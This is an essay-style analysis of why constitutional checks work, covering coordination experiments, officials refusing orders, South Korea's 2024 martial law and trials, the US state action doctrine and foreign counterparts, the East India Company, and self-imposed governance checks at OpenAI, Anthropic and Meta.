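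*Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) argues that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. Such success is unusual. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within sixteen years.

Cason and Mui tested the game on students playing for money. When the computer regrouped the players at random every round and they could not communicate, leaders exploited someone in about 93% of rounds. Keeping the same three players together for an uncertain number of rounds only reduced this to 88%. The main reason, which Weingast had not considered, is that a leader can also remember what the other players did in earlier rounds. In one treatment, when only the favoured player resisted at the start, the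 leader made that player the next victim in 8 of 9 cases.

Exploitation fell to 53% when the two followers could privately tell each other whether they meant to resist. The favoured player's message mattered most. When both said they would resist, they did so together 65% of the time, compared with less than 3% when only the victim said so. Cason and Mui later replaced each player with a group and found the same rates of exploitation and resistance. None of the students risked prison, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to real dictatorships, but even without that risk they resisted much less than the good outcome requires.

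### The people who carry out orders

A ruler usually exploits citizens through other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, tax collectors can delay, lawyers can decline to approve an order, and clerks can leak it or testify about it later. Delay is often safest, because a superior may not be able to tell it from incompetence.

Officials who carry out a ruler's orders also have to guess what their colleagues will do. A prison governor can dismiss one guard who refuses to beat a protester and ask another, but has nobody to ask if every guard refuses. Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, argue that human rights laws can help if officials know them and know that their colleagues do too, because each can then expect the others to refuse. In March 2004, for example, senior officials in the US justice department refused to certify that a secret surveillance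 programme was legal. President George W. Bush renewed it without their certification, but agreed to change it when he learned that several of them and the director of the FBI were ready to resign together.

Coups also depend on officers' guesses about what other officers will do. Suppose an officer gains 4 by joining a coup that succeeds and loses 10 by joining one that fails. An officer who stays loyal loses 2 if the government falls and nothing if it survives. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected payoff is 14*p* − 10 for joining and −2*p* for staying loyal, so the officer should join only if *p* is above 62.5%. Since a coup's chances depend on how many officers join, it can succeed mainly because they expect it to. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, found that plotters try to seize a broadcasting station early to convince other officers that they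 have already won.

Governments can use broadcasts to resist a coup, too. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle put on his uniform, spoke on television and radio, and forbade soldiers to obey the generals. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, many stopped cooperating with their officers, and the coup collapsed within days.

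### South Korea, 2024 to 2026

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024, after a long conflict with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. The military command then banned all political activity, including the Assembly's. The constitution permits special measures affecting the executive and the courts under martial law, but gives no such power over the legislature. It also obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it, so 151 of the 300 could end it if they managed to meet.

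Members hurried to the building, and some climbed the fence to get past the police. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast himself climbing it and asked citizens to come. Thousands did, and some blocked military vehicles. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about 1 am, 190 members, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. His cabinet lifted it about three and a half hours later.

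The troops only partly obeyed. Special forces arrived late because an officer responsible for the airspace over Seoul repeatedly refused to let their helicopters in when nobody would explain their mission. Their commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to break down the doors and drag the members out, but the troops never did so. A colonel in the capital's defence command testified that he had told reinforcements to stop short of a bridge and wait.

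Officers who might face blame had reason to exaggerate their reluctance, and Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove Assembly members. But armed soldiers were inside the building for nearly half an hour before the vote and did not clear the chamber. The Constitutional Court later concluded that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

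The vote was decisive, and it depended on the soldiers being half-hearted. They could have prevented a majority by keeping out just 40 of the 190 members. Before the vote, an officer who disobeyed was taking a personal risk in a dispute that either side might win. Afterwards, every commander knew that martial law had lost its legal basis, and knew that the others knew it too. Troops began to leave well before the cabinet acted.

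South Korea's history shows how much a ruler's obedience to the rules can depend on soldiers. In May 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law to the whole country. The National Assembly was due to meet to discuss ending it, but soldiers kept the members out. Other troops killed well over a hundred people in Gwangju, and Chun became president that year.

Removing Yoon also took several attempts. Impeachment needed 200 votes, and the first motion failed on 7 December because nearly all of his party walked out. A week later 204 members voted for a second one. On 3 January 2025 his security service turned back investigators who had come to arrest him. When they returned on 15 January with many more police, most of the guards stood aside.

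The courts then ruled on what he had done:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Constitutional Court | Removed Yoon from office, finding that the decree lacked legal grounds and broke the required procedures |
| February 2026 | Trial court | Sentenced him to life in prison for insurrection; he appealed |
| July 2026 | Supreme Court | Upheld seven years for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the proclamation and using guards to resist arrest |
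| September 2026 | Seoul High Court | Upheld his acquittal on a perjury charge |
| December 2026 | Seoul High Court | Cut a 30-year sentence to 23 years for sending drones over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law |

*South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that Yoon summoned only 11 cabinet members before declaring martial law, and that several of them testified that he told them his decision without asking their opinion. He was not convicted on every charge. Judges cleared him of lying under oath and a higher court agreed, as Xinhua reported in *S. Korean appeals court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon in perjury trial* (2026). That is some evidence that the judges were not convicting him of whatever prosecutors alleged.

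No court could have stopped the soldiers that night. The judgments matter more for their effect on the next officer who receives such an order. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026), the court in the drone case also sentenced Yoon's defence minister to 23 years and a former counterintelligence commander to 10. An officer who expects to go to prison if the president fails needs more confidence that the president will succeed before obeying.

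### How rulers have come to need fewer people

Rulers know they depend on others who might refuse their orders, and they have found many ways to reduce that risk. One is to remove anyone who might refuse. Stalin's purges killed three of the Soviet army's five marshals and thousands of other officers, and the survivors had good reason not to confide in one another. The purges secured obedience but weakened the army before the German invasion of 1941.

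Rulers can also buy obedience more directly. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo for over thirty years, used its mineral wealth and foreign aid to pay his supporters and turn rivals against each other. Mines and oilfields make this easier, because a ruler who gets money from them doesn't need most taxpayers to cooperate. Rulers can also hire foreigners. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy recruits many of its security forces from countries such as Pakistan and Jordan, and these recruits have fewer ties to the country's Shia majority. In 2011 it also brought in Saudi troops while it suppressed mass protests.

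Surveillance makes coordination harder by exposing the first people to resist. Cason and Mui tested the effect of anonymity by shuffling the players' labels every round in some sessions, so that a leader could not tell who had resisted before. In those sessions, favoured players were significantly more likely to side with the victim.

Surveillance has required many workers. By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees, one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informants. On 9 October that year some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the forces assembled to stop them let them pass. The secret police knew a great deal about the opposition, but stopping the march by force still required someone to order the shooting and others to carry it out.

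People often carry out such orders even when they could safely refuse. In July 1942 a German police battalion of about 500 men received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Its commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found that only about a dozen accepted at once, though others dropped out later. The battalion shot about 1,500 people that day. Fear of punishment cannot explain why most of these men took part. Browning emphasises conformity, since a man who stepped forward left the killing to his comrades and risked looking weak.

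Conformity can also lead people to refuse harmful orders. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, 26 of 40 people followed instructions to give a stranger what they were told were electric shocks, up to the highest level. In a version where two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, only 4 of 40 went that far. Some participants may have guessed that the shocks were fake, which makes the absolute numbers doubtful but does not easily explain such a large difference between the two versions.

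Tyrants depend on obedience, as La Boétie argued, but withdrawing it is harder than he thought. The evidence supports the narrower claim that formal checks work partly because rulers have needed many people to carry out their orders. A court ruling or a vote in parliament gives soldiers and officials a shared reason to refuse an order and to expect that others will refuse it too. It has much less effect when those people are loyal to the ruler, frightened or well paid, and it would have even less if a ruler could replace them with machines.

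## Constitutional limits that bind states and not private power

Term limits, vetoes and impeachment apply to public officials. Someone who owns a bank, a newspaper or a satellite network can keep it for life, and no senate can remove the owner for abusing it. Most constitutions leave such private power to ordinary law, including criminal, contract and property law.

The usual reason for applying constitutional limits to states and not private parties is that courts and police can restrain a private wrongdoer, such as a landlord who locks out a tenant, more easily than they can restrain rulers who may control those institutions. Private parties also have rights that these limits could infringe. A church that had to treat all religions equally, as a government must, could no longer insist that its priests share its faith.

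Relying on the state to control private power works only if the state is able and willing to do so, and some drafters doubted that it would be. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans slavery by private individuals as well as by governments, because state governments had protected slaveholders for generations.

### The state action doctrine

Under the state action doctrine in the United States, most constitutional rights bind government and not private parties. The classic statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in the *Civil Rights Cases* of 1883. An 1875 federal law had given people of every race equal access to inns, trains and theatres, and made it a crime to refuse them. The Court struck it down by eight votes to one. The Fourteenth Amendment, on which Congress had mainly relied, bars *states* from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws. Justice Joseph Bradley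 reasoned that if neither a state law nor someone acting with a state's authority had caused the refusal, it was "simply a private wrong", and the victim should seek a remedy under state law.

Bradley assumed that state law would supply a remedy. He wrote that innkeepers and carriers in every state, as far as the Court knew, had to serve any unobjectionable customer who applied in good faith. But Tennessee, where a railway conductor had kept a black woman out of the ladies' car, had abolished the right to sue over such refusals in 1875. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter, called the majority's grounds "entirely too narrow and artificial" (reprinted in Dinan, *The Civil Rights Cases*). UCF Pressbooks' *Civil Rights Cases* notes that the Court has never overturned the decision. Congress got round it in 1964 by banning such discrimination under its power to regulate interstate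 commerce, after black travellers in much of the South had gone 81 years without a remedy.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) took a broader view of which private parties the Constitution binds. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned all of Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including its streets, homes and sewers, and paid a deputy sheriff to police it. The deputy arrested Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, for handing out religious literature near the post office without the company's permission. Alabama argued that the company could control people in Chickasaw as a homeowner controls guests. The Court disagreed, five to three. It asked whether the property worked like a public town, and reasoned that owners who open their property to the public for their own advantage must accept more limits on how they run it. The ruling mattered beyond Chickasaw, since about half of the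 country's soft-coal miners had lived in company houses in the early 1920s.

Later courts kept the comparison with a town and dropped most of the reasoning about openness. In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court let a shopping centre ban leaflets that had nothing to do with its business, because inviting the public in does not make private property public. Two years later it ruled that a privately owned electricity company with a monopoly did not owe a customer a constitutional hearing before cutting off her power, though in 1978 it held that a city-owned utility did.

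The current test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Cmty. Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York requires cable companies to set aside channels for the public, and the city had chosen a private nonprofit to run them in Manhattan. The nonprofit suspended two producers after showing their film criticising it. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not apply. Performing a public function makes a private body a state actor only if the function is one "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State". A private body can also become a state actor if the government compels its action or acts jointly with it.

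Few activities pass the public-function test. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the precedents are mostly limited to running elections and company towns. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that governments could now escape their constitutional duties by handing a job to a private body. Her objection is serious because the city had created the role that the nonprofit filled, and state law required the nonprofit to take programmes in the order they arrived.

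Most recent disputes concern social media. In *Children’s Health Defense v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by an anti-vaccine group after Facebook had labelled its posts false and disabled its donation button. The group had to show that a rule imposed by the state caused the harm and that Meta, which owns Facebook, could fairly count as a state actor. It failed to show the first because Meta had applied its own policy, even though members of Congress had pressed the company to act. One judge dissented in part, thinking that Meta's dealings with the government might be enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Rutherford Institute's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open for Government to Censor Speech* warns that officials may now use social media companies as proxies.

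In January 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a user's similar claim against TikTok. The user argued that government oversight of the app's algorithm had made TikTok a state actor, but could not connect that oversight to the removal of any particular viewpoint. Goldman (2026), in *TikTok Isn’t a U.S. State Actor (So Far)*, lists dozens of earlier cases of this kind, nearly all of which the companies won. He thinks the TikTok dismissal is fragile because the government was so closely involved in choosing the company's new owners.

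Courts sometimes have to decide whether a public employee acted for the state or as a private person. In 2024 the Supreme Court heard the case of a city manager who had blocked a critic from his Facebook page. It ruled unanimously that an official's posts count as state action only if the official had actual authority to speak for the government and claimed to be using it (UNC School of Government, *When Can a Public Official Face Liability for Blocking Users*, 2024).

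### One leaflet, three owners

Suppose a resident writes a leaflet accusing the local shipyard of poisoning the river and hands it out on the main street. If the city owns the street and its police stop her, she will win in court. A city can keep people from blocking the pavement, but it cannot completely ban leaflets about public affairs.

If the shipyard owns the whole town and its guards stop her, she has the same right under *Marsh*. She may need it most there, since the leaflet is about the owner. If the shipyard owns only a shopping centre, she has no constitutional right to hand out leaflets there.

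She then posts the leaflet on a platform that half the town reads. The platform deletes it and closes her account. Under the test in *Children's Health Defense*, she loses because the platform applied its own rules. She would probably still lose if the mayor had asked for the deletion and the platform had agreed that the post broke its rules. If the mayor had threatened to punish the platform unless it deleted the post, she could sue the mayor, because officials may not coerce a company into suppressing speech.

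These tests depend on whose property it was and whose rule was applied. They don't measure how many readers she lost or whether she could reach them another way, even though she may lose more readers from the platform's decision than from a ban on the street.

### Countries whose rights reach private parties

German courts can take a private party's power into account under a doctrine that comes from the Federal Constitutional Court's Lüth judgment (*BVerfGE 7, 198*, 1958). Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a new film by Veit Harlan, who had directed the Nazi propaganda film *Jud Süß*. The new film's producer and distributor won an order against Lüth under a private-law rule that forbids deliberately harming others in an immoral way. The Constitutional Court overturned the order. It said that basic rights mainly protect citizens against the state but also express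 values that apply throughout the legal system. Judges must therefore interpret open-ended terms in private law, such as "immoral", in the light of those rights.

Lüth relied on his freedom of speech to defeat the film companies' claim against him, rather than suing them for violating it. The Constitutional Court reviewed whether the lower court had given that freedom enough weight. Lawyers call this indirect horizontal effect. Stein, in *Lüth and Elfes*, notes that courts elsewhere have drawn on the judgment in developing their own versions of the doctrine.

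German football clubs banned a young fan from every stadium in the league after a clash between supporters. In its *Order of the First Senate of 11 April 2018*, the Federal Constitutional Court said that people are in principle free to choose whom they deal with, but that specific circumstances can require private bodies to treat people equally. The duty applied to the stadiums because they were open to a mass audience and exclusion from them cut someone off from an important part of social life. The clubs therefore needed an objective reason for the ban and normally had to hear the fan's side. The fan lost because the clubs had good grounds to fear further violence.

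Facebook users have more protection against the company's moderation decisions in Germany than in the United States. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court ruled that Facebook must tell users when it removes a post, and must normally give them reasons and a chance to reply before it suspends an account. Facebook can still suspend the account after considering the reply.

South Africa's constitution goes further. Section 8(2) binds a private person or company to a right "if, and to the extent that, it is applicable", taking into account the nature of the right and of the duty it would impose. In 2011 the Constitutional Court applied this to a private trust seeking to evict a state school from its land. The trust did not have to provide an education, but it had to avoid interfering with the one the pupils were receiving. The court delayed the eviction while officials looked for other schools.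 In 2017 it ruled that a farm worker could put in a ceiling, an indoor water supply and a second window at her own expense, although the owner of her home objected.

India's constitution has long applied some rights to private parties. It forbids anyone to exclude people from shops, hotels or public restaurants because of their caste, race or religion, which is close to the rule the US Supreme Court struck down in 1883. In January 2023, in *Kaushal Kishor v. State of Uttar Pradesh*, India's Supreme Court held by four votes to one that citizens can also enforce the rights to free speech and to life and liberty against private parties. The majority did not explain which private parties owe which duties, so the ruling gives someone deciding whether to sue much less guidance than the German or South African tests do.

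These systems let courts respond to private power that legislators have overlooked, but they also give judges more discretion. A designer who distrusts judges has some reason to prefer the American rule, under which it is fairly clear that the Constitution doesn't bind a company.

### Freedom, exit and competition

American courts defend their rule as a protection for private freedom. The Ninth Circuit gave the example of a newspaper, which might have to print every writer's work if the First Amendment bound it. The argument is good for newspapers, churches and political clubs, which exist to promote some views over others, but weak for an electricity company, which has no message to protect. It was weak even in the cable case. The American Constitution Society's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* points out that New York law already denied the channels' owner any editorial discretion,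 so the owner had no such freedom for the ruling to protect.

Defenders of the limit also say that people can leave a private body much more easily than a country. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects this argument in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that a firm governs its workers, because it gives them orders and punishes disobedience, and that most workers have no say in how it does so. Many American employers can dismiss someone for a political remark made on a day off. In her view, such a firm is a dictatorship even though its workers can quit, just as Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. The economist Tyler Cowen replies in the same book that firms must compete for workers and so treat most of them reasonably well.

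Being able to leave protects people less when leaving costs them more. If changing jobs would cost a worker $6,000 in lost pay, the employer can impose rules that the worker would pay up to $6,000 to avoid. If the employer also owns the worker's house, and moving would cost another $4,000, that limit rises to $10,000. Almost 80% of soft-coal miners in West Virginia lived in company houses in the early 1920s, compared with 9% in Illinois and Indiana, so a mine owner's power over workers varied greatly from state to state. The US Federal Trade Commission more recently estimated that about 30 million workers, nearly one in five, had signed agreements not to work for a competitor. Cowen's reply is much weaker for these workers than for a waiter in a large city.

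Competition also protects minorities poorly. Suppose a hotel turns away ten black travellers a night, and fifteen white guests would go elsewhere if it admitted them. The hotel would lose money by admitting them, and any rival faces the same customers. Many hotel owners in the segregated South were in roughly this position, and adding more hotels would not have changed it.

The case for exempting private bodies from constitutional limits is strong when people can easily go elsewhere or when the body exists to express a view, but weak when the body controls something people cannot do without. American constitutional doctrine mostly does not distinguish between these cases, so Americans depend on ordinary law to do so.

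### Ordinary laws that do constitutional work

Several branches of ordinary law restrain private power in ways that resemble constitutional checks.

| Law | What it limits | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Deals between rivals, abuse of a dominant position, mergers that reduce competition | Competition authorities; businesses and customers who sue |
| Labour law | Unsafe work, unpaid wages, some dismissals, retaliation against unions | Inspectors, labour boards and courts; unions |
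| Duties of common carriers | Refusing customers or treating them unfairly | Regulators; customers who sue |
| Company law | Directors who run a company for their own benefit | Shareholders and courts |
| EU Digital Services Act | How online platforms remove posts and handle the dangers their services create | The European Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for most others |

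Competition law comes closest to the separation of powers, because governments can use it to stop a firm from absorbing its rivals or to break the firm up. In 1911 the US Supreme Court upheld an order splitting Standard Oil into 34 companies. But the law prohibits only particular ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, so a firm that wins one with a better product has done nothing illegal. Enforcement is also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, but in September 2025 the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

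Labour law protects workers who act together, for example by asking for higher pay or forming a union. It gives most American workers little protection when they speak alone about politics, which is Anderson's main complaint. It also depends on the government to appoint the people who enforce it. After President Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of that year.

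Common carriers are businesses, such as railways and telephone companies, that must serve everyone on reasonable terms. *Marsh* cited privately owned ferries and turnpikes to show that their owners have never been as free to run them as a farmer is to run a farm. Telephone companies have related duties to protect their customers' data. In June 2026 the Supreme Court sided eight to one with the Federal Communications Commission over $100 million in fines against AT&T and Verizon, which had let others buy access to their customers' locations (Lucas, 2026, *SCOTUS Delivers 8-1 Blow to AT&T, Verizon in $100M FCC Case*).

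It would be harder to give social media platforms a carrier's duties. Texas tried in 2021 by barring large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. In 2024 the Supreme Court sent that law and a similar one from Florida back to the lower courts, for reasons "separate from the First Amendment merits", as quoted in Reason. But the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it chooses and arranges the posts in its feed. The First Amendment, which does not stop a platform from deleting the resident's leaflet, may therefore stop a legislature from making the platform restore it. Many other state laws on platforms face similar challenges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media*.

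Company law gives a firm something like a constitution, with a board, votes and duties of loyalty. These mainly protect shareholders, not others affected by the firm's decisions, and a founder can escape most of them by keeping shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls well over half of the votes at Meta with about an eighth of its shares. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, although the shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Anderson recommends something similar.

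Of these laws, the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, uses methods most like those of a constitution. A platform must have due regard for users' fundamental rights when it enforces its own terms. If it deletes the resident's leaflet, it must tell her why, let her complain, and take part if she appeals to an outside dispute body, though it does not have to accept that body's decision. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create, such as those to elections, pay for independent audits, and give researchers data.

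The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide yearly turnover. It issued its first fine in December 2025, charging X €120 million for misleading users with its blue checkmarks, running an inadequate advertising archive and denying researchers data. A regulator with the power to restrain a company can still struggle against a government that supports the company. The US government denounced the decision and, later that month, barred a former commissioner who had championed the law from entering the country.

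### The East India Company

All these laws assume that the state is stronger than the company. The English East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, tested that assumption. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. By the early 1800s it had about 200,000 soldiers. Its directors answered to shareholders in London, and nobody in Bengal could vote them out. During the famine of 1769 and 1770, the Company kept collecting the land tax while a large part of the population died.

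Parliament gained control in stages:

| Date | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Created a governor-general and council for Bengal and a Crown court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their political correspondence |
| 1784 | Set up a Board of Control, made up of government ministers and advisers, that could direct the Company's civil and military policy |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
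| 1833 | Ended its remaining trade and left it to govern India for the Crown |
| 1858 | Transferred its territories and army to the Crown |

Parliament took 19 years from the grant of Bengal's taxes to establish regular supervision, and 93 to take over the government. Many members of Parliament owned the Company's shares or owed it favours. When the Commons passed a stronger bill in 1783, the Company campaigned against it and George III persuaded the Lords to reject it. Trying to punish individuals worked no better. The Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, in 1787, and the Lords acquitted him eight years later.

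Parliament eventually brought the East India Company under control because the Company depended on it. The Company had to ask for a loan of £1.4 million to avoid bankruptcy, and accepting the 1773 law was one condition of the loan. It also had to renew its charter every twenty years. Its directors and their money were in London, thousands of miles from its army. The Crown finally took over the Company's rule in India only after much of that army rebelled in 1857.

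Parliament had taken control of the Company but had given Indians no means of controlling Parliament itself. The Crown governed them for another 89 years, and for most of that time very few Indians could vote for anyone with power over the Crown's government.

### Power that breaks no law

Ordinary law mostly applies to people in particular roles or to particular acts. Competition law covers dominant firms, mergers and deals between rivals, labour law covers employers, and the Digital Services Act covers online services. A rich individual may fall outside all of these laws and still do things that a constitution would forbid an official to do.

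In 2016 a Florida jury awarded the wrestler Hulk Hogan $140 million from Gawker Media, which had published part of a sex tape of him. Gawker went bankrupt. The technology investor Peter Thiel, whom Gawker had outed as gay in 2007, had secretly paid for the lawsuit, and said he had spent about $10 million on cases against the company. Hogan had a real complaint, and paying for someone else's lawsuit was legal. If a mayor had secretly used city money to ruin Gawker in revenge for its coverage, Gawker could have sued the city for violating the First Amendment, but it had no such claim against Thiel, a private citizen.

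A similar gap appears when someone repeats lawful acts on a large scale. Anyone may look up a council member's property records, watch the council meet, write to the member's donors or support a rival candidate. Someone who did all of this to every council member in the country every day could frighten many of them out of opposing him. Laws against stalking, bribery and threats would prohibit some versions of this campaign. If each act stayed within those laws, a court would usually have no reason to consider their combined effect.

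Mei and Broyde (2025) describe a related gap in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*. They argue that algorithms, often from private companies, now help decide who receives welfare, housing or legal status, and that this amounts to governing. They want elected bodies to authorise such systems and courts to review them under the constitution. These measures would help where a government uses the system or hands it a public function, but they would not reach a private person who uses AI for his own lawful purposes, since he exercises no authority that a legislature granted and could withdraw.

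## Checks that AI companies have placed on themselves

Company law normally lets a firm's founders and shareholders decide how much risk to take with other people's safety. Some technology companies have given outsiders power over some of their decisions, or have publicly promised to restrain themselves. Madison's test applies to these arrangements as it does to a senate. They are "parchment barriers", limits that exist only on paper, unless someone other than the person in charge has both the motive and the means to say no.

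### OpenAI's board and the staff who could leave

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it, and left the nonprofit's board in control. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by 2023, had no seat on the board. On paper this was a strong check, because the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking anyone who stood to profit from the company.

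On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Four days later, he was set to return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The board still had the legal power to keep Altman out, but if it had done so, it would have controlled a company with hardly any staff or money. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft already had rights to use much of OpenAI's technology, so it could hope to continue the work with the same people. A planned sale of employees' shares to investors, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was also in doubt without Altman.

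In South Korea, soldiers' reluctance to carry out orders helped parliament stop a president. OpenAI's employees threatened a similar refusal by saying they would quit, and this defeated the board that was supposed to restrain the chief executive. They could make the threat at little risk once they knew that nearly all their colleagues would leave too and that jobs were waiting.

The board may have been wrong about Altman, and it explained its decision so poorly that employees had little reason to take its side. A later independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. But a board that needs the staff's approval to dismiss the chief executive is a much weaker check than the one OpenAI's legal documents described.

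In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it agreed to keep that control. The restructuring closed in October 2025 and removed the cap on investors' returns. It left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company and Microsoft with about 27%. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and one of its committees can stop the release of a model it considers unsafe. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so to check the company they would have to overrule themselves.

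The attorneys general are a more promising check than the 2023 board because employees cannot defeat them by resigning. They supervise charities and made OpenAI accept conditions, including that its directors consider only the mission when making safety decisions. A private lawsuit is slower. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring before trial, and it had closed by the time she cleared the case for a jury in January 2026.

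### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its main internal check is a trust whose trustees hold no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to stockholders, although AI could do great harm to people who own no stock. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, who serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal.

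The trust's power grew in stages. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for it to elect one of five directors, then two, then three. By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the trust could elect four of seven. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five kinds of stock:

| Stock | Main holders | Vote | Claim on profits |
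|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | The public and the co-founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| Class F, a single share | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors | No |
| Class T, a single share | The trust | Elects the other four directors | No |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| Class N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

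Suppose Anthropic's founders want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid it, because the filing denies them authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). But they can ask the directors they elected to stop the release, and replace any who refuse. The trustees' four directors could then outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

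The trust's majority on the board depends on the trustees filling their seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous writer's reading of the company's charter, reports that one of the trustees' directors resigned in May 2026 and that they had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors elected by the trust on a board of six. The charter let the chief executive break most ties, so during those months the trust's directors could have lost the kind of dispute their majority was created for.

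The founders may also be able to take away the trust's power. In 2023 Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the 2026 filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. If that is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while most employees support it or stay neutral. At OpenAI, employees sided overwhelmingly with the chief executive.

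Outside shareholders have less formal power. According to the filing, holders of Class A stock generally cannot change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. They have other ways to apply pressure. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and that suppliers' contracts govern when it can draw some of its financing. Zinner adds that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

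The trustees' motives are harder to judge than their means. Madison relied on ambition, and someone with no financial stake has less to gain from a fight, though OpenAI's directors removed Altman when they too had little to gain financially. They failed because they lacked the means to make their decision last. A trustee also needs to recognise a danger that the company's experts may play down. Only one of the original five trustees remains. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), his three colleagues are a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. The fifth seat was empty in October 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

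### Meta's founder and its Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Meta comes from shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares have one. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else owns ordinary shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is

10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*).

If one owner's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, that owner needs only about 9.1% of the company to hold a majority of the votes. With 12.5%, the owner holds about 59% of the votes. Meta's directors can dismiss Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, but he can replace the directors. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, and he has outvoted them.

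Founders defend such shares as protection against investors who want quick profits. Lichtenberg cites data showing that technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't clearly show that investors have suffered, though stronger companies may find it easier to insist on such terms. They also don't measure harm to anyone else.

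Anthropic's founders need even less ownership to control the general vote, since their special share carries 50.1% of it however much other stock they give away. But that vote elects only a minority of the board, and no founder controls it alone. If no majority of the founders agrees, the share's votes follow those of Class A. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

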